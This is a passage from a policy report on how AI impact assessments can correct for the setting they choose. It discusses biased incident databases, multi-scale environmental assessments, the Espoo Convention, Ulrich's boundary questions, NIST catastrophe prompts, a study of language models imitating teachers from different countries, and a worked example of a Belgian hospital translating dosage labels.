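"Global South" is itself a poor reference setting because sources disagree about which countries belong to it. Abungu and colleagues count more than 130 countries and leave out China and Singapore, while Galdon Clavell and Magaard include Singapore. Depending on the definition, Singapore's red-teaming is an example of either the region assessing itself or a rich neighbour assessing it.

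The evidence also comes from few countries. The African systems in the 13 assessments were in Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, four of the continent's 54 countries. Kenya is the only African member of the institutes' network. Nairobi has an active civil society and a government that takes part in these exercises, so findings from there may not hold in Eritrea, where many of the people at risk from those Tigrinya mistranslations live.

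Differences within a country can be just as large. Eticas audited Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient is likely to get worse. Using records from one hospital, the audit found that among patients aged 18 to 39, 68% of the men the system flagged were actually at risk, compared with 39% of the women. The system also missed younger women in danger more often than it should have. An assessment with a single row for Brazil would hide these differences, and one with a single row for the Global South would hide even Brazil's overall results.

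Records of past incidents should help assessors see where harm occurs. The United Nations mentions two independent databases, one maintained by the OECD and the other by MIT. The OECD's monitor relies on media reports, and the media cover some places far more than others. In the earlier comparison of English-language news, for example, the United States supplied far more articles than the four African countries combined.

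A mistranslation in a clinic enters a database of this kind only if somebody notices the error, connects it to AI, and tells a journalist, and the story then appears in a language the database covers. Suppose each of these four steps has a 50% chance of happening in a rich country and a 20% chance in a poor one. Then about 6% of incidents in the rich country would enter the database (0.5⁴), against 0.16% in the poor one (0.2⁴). If both countries had the same number of incidents, the database would show about 39 times as many in the rich one.

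The percentages are invented, but differences in reporting compound at every stage, so even moderate ones could produce a very misleading map. Slow exclusion is even harder to record. A market trader turned down by a credit model may never learn that a model was involved, and has no obvious moment to report it.

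## How can assessors correct for the setting they chose?

Incident databases won't fill these gaps, because they miss so many harms. Assessors have to look beyond their own setting while they are still writing the assessment. Most procedures for doing this require few resources, but the evidence that they work comes mainly from case studies and from environmental policy, where assessors faced the same problem decades ago.

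### Record what the assessment leaves out

The simplest correction is to list what the assessors left out, why, and who covers it instead. The list reveals no new risks, but it shows readers which gaps the assessors know about.

Naming who covers an excluded risk takes the most effort and is probably the most useful part. A hospital team could write "effects abroad are out of scope" in a few seconds and learn nothing. If it had to find an organisation that covers those effects and ask for confirmation, it might discover that none does. When the *International AI Safety Report* dropped several subjects, it named another body, the UN panel, which later covered most of them.

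*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends that developers of general-purpose models document the options they considered for reducing a risk and the reasons for their choice. Developers can leave sensitive details, such as security weaknesses, out of the public version, especially if auditors can still see them.

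### Search again in a different setting

To look for risks they missed in the original setting, assessors can repeat the search in another setting, keeping the system, form and time limit the same. A wider setting helps with harms that are thinly spread, a narrower one with harms that are lost in an average, and a foreign one with safeguards the assessors had taken for granted. Ideally, someone who hasn't read the original list of risks does the new search.

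The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment studied ecosystems at several scales between 2001 and 2005. Its global working groups assessed the whole world, while more than 30 other teams assessed smaller areas, from southern Africa down to groups of villages. The global and local findings on fresh water broadly agreed, but water around São Paulo and in the Laguna Lake basin in the Philippines was in much worse condition than the global findings suggested. Local teams in India, the Sinai and southern Africa also found that poor communities relied on the variety of local species to protect them against risk, which people working at larger scales had often missed. The smaller-scale work also made unfairness between social groups easier to see.

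The global assessors could underestimate a threat, and they sometimes overestimated one because they didn't know how local people had adapted to it. People working locally tended to neglect causes they had no power to change.

The results were hard to combine because the local teams chose many of their own questions and measures. Local findings matched the global ones less well on biodiversity than on water, because the teams defined and measured biodiversity in more varied ways. In Vilcanota, in the Peruvian Andes, Quechua communities reworked the study's framework around their own concepts, which presumably made the results more useful to them but harder for anyone else to compare. The places also weren't a representative sample, so nobody could add up the local results to check the global ones.

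An AI panel could avoid some of this trouble by giving every local team a few common questions and letting each team decide the rest of its assessment. The panel should expect to learn less from comparing the teams' results than from an experiment, because the teams may differ in people and methods as well as in setting, as the ecosystem teams did.

### Consult people outside the setting

Some governments have a legal duty to consult their neighbours. Under the Espoo Convention, a treaty on environmental assessment that European and North American governments signed in 1991, a country planning certain kinds of project must notify any other country likely to suffer significant harm, and must do so no later than it informs its own public. The affected country can then take part in the assessment, its residents get a chance to comment equivalent to that of people near the project, and the two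 governments consult each other. The planning country must take the results into account and send the affected country its final decision with reasons, but it can still go ahead with the project.

If the governments disagree about whether there will be harm across the border, the affected country can take the question to a commission of experts. Romania was the first to do so, over a shipping canal that Ukraine was digging through the Danube delta. In 2006 the commission concluded that significant harm to Romania's side was likely, which Ukraine had disputed, but Ukraine had opened the first stage of the canal two years earlier.

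The treaty covers a list of physical projects, such as refineries, motorways and large dams, but not AI systems. A similar duty for AI would be harder to apply because the people a model affects could be anywhere, while a map shows who lives downstream of a dam. A regulator could start from what the supplier already knows, such as the countries where it has customers, the languages it offers and the places where its contractors label data.

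Companies can consult affected people without a treaty. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers of general-purpose models deliberate with the communities they affect. Their examples extend well beyond users to people who label data or review content, artists and authors whose work developers scrape for training, and people whose livelihoods the system changes. A stakeholder table that started with where the system is used would leave out many of them.

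### Ulrich's twelve questions

Even when assessors consult other people, someone has to decide whom to consult. Werner Ulrich's method for examining boundaries, introduced earlier, includes twelve questions that make such decisions explicit. Ulrich and Reynolds sort the questions into four groups, paraphrased here.

| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Who benefits? What is the purpose? What counts as an improvement? |
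| Control | Who decides? What resources do they control? What conditions of success lie outside their control? |
| Knowledge | Who provides expertise? What knowledge and skills are relevant? What do people treat as a guarantee of success? |
| Legitimacy | Who speaks for those who suffer harm but have no say? What chance do they have to challenge the plan? How much room is there to reconcile different views of the world? |

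Assessors answer each question twice, once for how things are and once for how they ought to be. A gap between the two answers is a reason to reconsider the boundary. The questions are abstract, so td-net's *Emancipatory boundary critique*, a practical guide to the method, suggests preparing more concrete ones. In one of Ulrich's examples, a resident doubts that everyone in the region has the means and skills to adopt a new farming method, and asks whether the plan will serve only those who do.

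Reynolds used the questions in the 1990s to evaluate three rural development projects in Botswana, and interviewed 78 people involved in them. The main stated aim of all three was to promote participatory planning, and one measured its success by how many people took part and how many self-help schemes they started. Reynolds thought the rural poor should ultimately benefit, and asked whether they might gain more from better access to resources such as communal land, which government policy was allowing private owners to fence off. A team that accepted that project's own measure of success would have had little reason to ask about access to resources.

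The Botswana study also shows how easily other groups can stand in for the people affected. Government departments were the immediate beneficiaries of all three projects and claimed to act for the rural poor, while non-governmental organisations represented the interests of those left out. Reynolds recorded these assumptions, but an assessor with less time might have interviewed the officials and treated that as consulting the poor.

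A later project in Guyana went less smoothly. Eighteen people tried the questions on plans for the North Rupununi wetlands, home to the Makushi, an indigenous people. They understood the questions better when they had a clear purpose, such as describing the future they wanted. The questions on legitimacy, which concern people outside the boundary, got relatively few answers. Ulrich and Reynolds attribute this to a culture in which authority rests with village elders. The method therefore worked least well on the questions an assessor would most need when correcting for a setting.

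Software designers have also used the method to work out the requirements for Homesound, a system to safeguard elderly people who live alone (*Critical Requirements Engineering in Practice*, 2019). All of these are case studies. Reynolds, an experienced user of the method, carried out the one in Botswana, and Ulrich, who developed the method, worked with Reynolds on the one in Guyana. Neither study compared teams that used the questions with similar teams that didn't.

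The questions also can't settle where the boundary should go. An expert can't prove, for example, that a hospital should care about interpreters' jobs. In Ulrich's view, once everyone can see what a claim leaves out, choosing which boundary to act on is a matter of legitimacy and should be settled through democratic institutions.

### Prompts for catastrophic and cross-border harm

If the fault-tree findings apply here, a row marked "other" probably won't make a team think of a disaster, but naming the kinds of disaster might. In 2022, Barrett and colleagues proposed such prompts for the NIST framework, which was then a draft.

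Their guidance asks assessors to look for scenarios with severe consequences for society, including ones that seem unlikely or that nobody can yet measure. It adds a set of warning signs to an existing NIST scale for rating impacts:

- The same failure could occur in several critical services at once.
- Small harms could accumulate, or the same bias could affect a large part of the population.
- The system has many high-impact uses beyond the intended one.
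- Its developers have given it a goal that poorly represents what they want, such as a short-term measure in place of a long-term result.

Barrett and colleagues also suggest asking whether any answer would change over a period longer than the next year, and which future events should trigger a new assessment. One of their examples is much more powerful AI arriving earlier than expected.

The prompts help less with cross-border harm. The list of impacts runs from the organisation through individuals and groups to "the Nation or other societal impacts". A careful reader could include foreign societies under that last heading, but the list has no separate line for them. Assessors would do better to add their own question, such as "Who outside this country could the system harm, and how would we hear about it?"

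NIST adopted part of the idea. While it was drafting the framework, UC Berkeley, where Barrett and colleagues worked, submitted comments pointing out that older NIST cybersecurity guidance already directed users to a scale with a "catastrophic" rating. The final version, *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), advises organisations that where a system presents catastrophic risks, they should safely stop developing or deploying it until they can manage those risks. But soon after its release, Barrett and colleagues observed that it still treated such risks more as a challenge than as something to give detailed instructions on.

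The Berkeley group therefore wrote the instructions itself. In 2023 it published a profile, a version of NIST's guidance for developers of general-purpose models, which it updated in January 2025. It added a profile for AI agents in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). The White House has told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change when it revises the original framework. Teams that rely on the framework for ideas may soon have to think of those subjects on their own.

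Some evidence suggests that the prompts are usable. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, describe applying the profile to GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. They rated how far each developer had followed each step as high, medium, low or unclear. They acknowledge that they were outsiders assessing the models after release, and they had only public information. The exercise tested whether someone could apply the steps to real models, not whether a team with the prompts finds more risks than a team without them.

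### Can a language model supply the foreign view?

A team without contacts abroad could ask a language model to answer as someone from another country. This costs almost nothing, and a large survey has made it possible to check the answers.

*Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2026) compares four AI models' answers with those of 278,383 teachers surveyed by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The teachers rated how far they agreed with five statements about AI's benefits in education and five about its risks, on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers gave the same statements to the models, each with more and with less reasoning, and told them to answer first as a teacher and then as a teacher from a named country. They measured the gap between models and teachers as the average distance between a model's answer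 and the real national averages.

That made 16 comparisons, two for each of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. Naming the country significantly reduced the gap in four, increased it in four, and made no significant difference in the other eight.

| Model and reasoning | Subject | Gap with no country named | Gap with the country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | Benefits | 0.822 | 0.696 |
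| Gemini 3 Flash, high | Benefits | 0.562 | 0.504 |
| GPT-5.2, high | Risks | 0.425 | 0.402 |
| Grok 4 Fast, none | Benefits | 0.402 | 0.393 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, high | Benefits | 0.328 | 0.379 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, high | Risks | 0.130 | 0.152 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, low | Risks | 0.121 | 0.149 |
| Grok 4 Fast, high | Risks | 0.212 | 0.301 |

Gemini improved the most but still ended up further from the teachers than Claude, which got worse. Most models barely changed their answers from country to country, although the teachers differed a great deal. Teachers in Vietnam and Kazakhstan saw large benefits and few risks, while those in France and most Nordic countries were cautious on both counts. Before the researchers named a country, the models tended to describe a teacher who saw both high benefits and high risks, a combination more extreme than in any country surveyed.

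Gemini did much better at ranking countries. With low reasoning, its ranking for benefits correlated with the real ranking at 0.71, and its ranking for risks at 0.51. It might help a team choose which country to ask about a risk, even if it misjudges how worried people there are. Asking the same model repeatedly adds little, because its answers hardly varied over ten runs.

The test is a limited guide for impact assessors. The prompts were all in English, whereas the teachers answered in local languages, and newer models may do better. More importantly, the models rated risks that somebody had already written down. A model that misjudges how many Kenyan teachers worry about privacy could still suggest a risk that a Belgian team had missed. Tao and colleagues recommend using models to generate hypotheses and asking teachers before drawing conclusions, which seems right for assessments too.

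### The clinic example from start to finish

Suppose a hospital in Ghent wants to translate dosage labels and discharge notes with the model from the earlier example. The details below are invented.

The team's setting is the hospital, its patients and staff, and the first year of the contract. The team first lists four risks: a wrong dose in one of the common languages, a nurse acting on an unchecked translation, an outage at night, and patient records leaving the hospital.

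The team narrows its search by imagining a single patient who speaks Tigrinya, on the maternity ward at three in the morning. The hospital expects 12,000 translations a year, 60 of them in Tigrinya. If 10% of those 60 contained a serious error, compared with 1% of the rest, the overall error rate would be 1.05% and nobody would notice a problem. The team adds errors in rarely used languages to its list. Because there are only 60 Tigrinya translations a year, it can pay a person to check every one.

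The wider search covers all Belgian hospitals. If most of them bought the same model, telephone interpreters might leave the profession, and the hospital would have nobody to call during an outage. The team adds this risk and decides to keep paying an interpreting service for a minimum number of hours.

The team chooses a rural clinic in Malawi as its foreign setting. A language model's output suggests the clinic would lack interpreters and reliable internet. The team then calls a nurse who works at one, and she expects staff would photograph labels with their own phones because the clinic has only one computer. Nurses in Ghent might do the same when the ward's computers are busy, so the team adds patient data on private phones to its list of risks. It had assumed everyone would use the official equipment. It is now considering a shared tablet for each ward.

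Ulrich's questions reveal a flaw in the hospital's reliance on nurses to check translations. A nurse who can't read Tigrinya can't see that a dose is wrong. The team adds this to the list and limits unaided checking to languages the nurse reads. The contract had measured success in minutes saved, but because of the question about improvement, it will now also measure how many patients can explain their treatment correctly.

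The team finds two more risks by using the prompts for catastrophe and cross-border harm. An update from the supplier could introduce the same dosing error in every hospital overnight, so the team will rerun a test set of 50 labels after each update. Patients take discharge notes to doctors in other countries, who may rely on a bad translation. Printing the Dutch original beside the translation would give those doctors something to check it against.

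Finally, two Eritrean patients and an interpreter read the draft. They warn that, out of politeness, some patients say they have understood when they haven't. The team adds this too, and staff will ask patients to repeat the instructions in their own words, with an interpreter if the medicine is dangerous.

The list now has 11 risks instead of four, and the hospital can act on each of the seven new ones. The team also records what it has left out.

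| Left out | Reason | Who covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Every hospital losing the model at once | Needs national figures | The health ministry, which has confirmed this and has the supplier's name |
| Working conditions of people who labelled the training data | The hospital can't inspect them | The supplier, which hasn't replied; the team will ask again before renewing |
| Languages that no current patient speaks | The hospital has no one to test them | The hospital, when such a patient first arrives |
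| Effects after the first year | The contract may end | The hospital, at its annual review |
| Military use of the same model | The hospital has no information | Nobody the team could find |

### What the corrections cost

The most practical objection to a longer list is that it leaves less time for each risk. With 20 hours available, the team in Ghent could have spent five hours on each of its original four risks, but would have less than two for each of 11. The risks don't all need equal time, though. Dosing errors deserve most of it, and printing the Dutch original needs only a short discussion. Barrett and colleagues similarly suggest that organisations use a few screening questions to decide which systems need an in-depth assessment.

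A longer list could also distort the ratings if people divide a fixed amount of concern among the rows, as they seem to do with probabilities. Teams can reduce that danger by rating each risk separately and merging rows that describe the same harm.

The complaint that people will do all this superficially is harder to answer. A tired team can answer each of Ulrich's twelve questions with one word. Official guidance won't prevent this, since NIST's *AI RMF Playbook* is voluntary and organisations can use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like. A reviewer could ask what each correction changed in the design, the contract or the list of exclusions. If a correction changes nothing in ten assessments in a row, the organisation should probably drop it and spend the time on analysis.

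Some critics would also say that a hospital can't be responsible for mines, armies and the balance of power. In the 2025 profile, Barrett and colleagues sensibly advise an organisation to take on a task if it has enough information or capability to act constructively, or substantially more than others in the supply chain. For example, the supplier can test the system in 100 languages once for all its customers, but only the hospital knows that one nurse covers two wards at night. A company could abuse this rule by claiming to know less than it does, so the rule works best if a regulator can check such claims. For tasks the rule doesn't assign to it, the hospital need only pass on what it knows and record what it left out.

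### Which corrections suit whom?

A hospital should start with the narrower search, the list of exclusions, and a conversation with patients and interpreters, because these use knowledge it already has or can get within a week. A call to a clinic abroad is worth making if someone on the staff has a contact there. The hospital needs only a few of the catastrophe prompts, mainly the one about the same failure happening everywhere, because its supplier can better answer the others.

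A regulator can do the wider search better than any hospital because it can compare many assessments. If 200 hospitals have written "nobody" beside the same risk, the regulator has found a gap that it can fill or report to the government. It is also well placed to notify other countries, along the lines of the Espoo Convention, when a supplier under its authority plans to sell a system there. Ulrich's questions would be useful before the regulator writes a form for thousands of organisations, because a missing heading would affect all of them.

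An international panel already has the widest setting, so it gains most from adding narrower ones. It could commission local assessments that share a few questions, to avoid the comparison problems of the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, and regional bodies such as the proposed African safety institute could run some of them. The panel has to start these assessments early enough for the results to influence its own report. If its mandate excludes a subject, a new search won't help, but the panel can name the body that covers the subject and say when that body last published an assessment, or that it never has.
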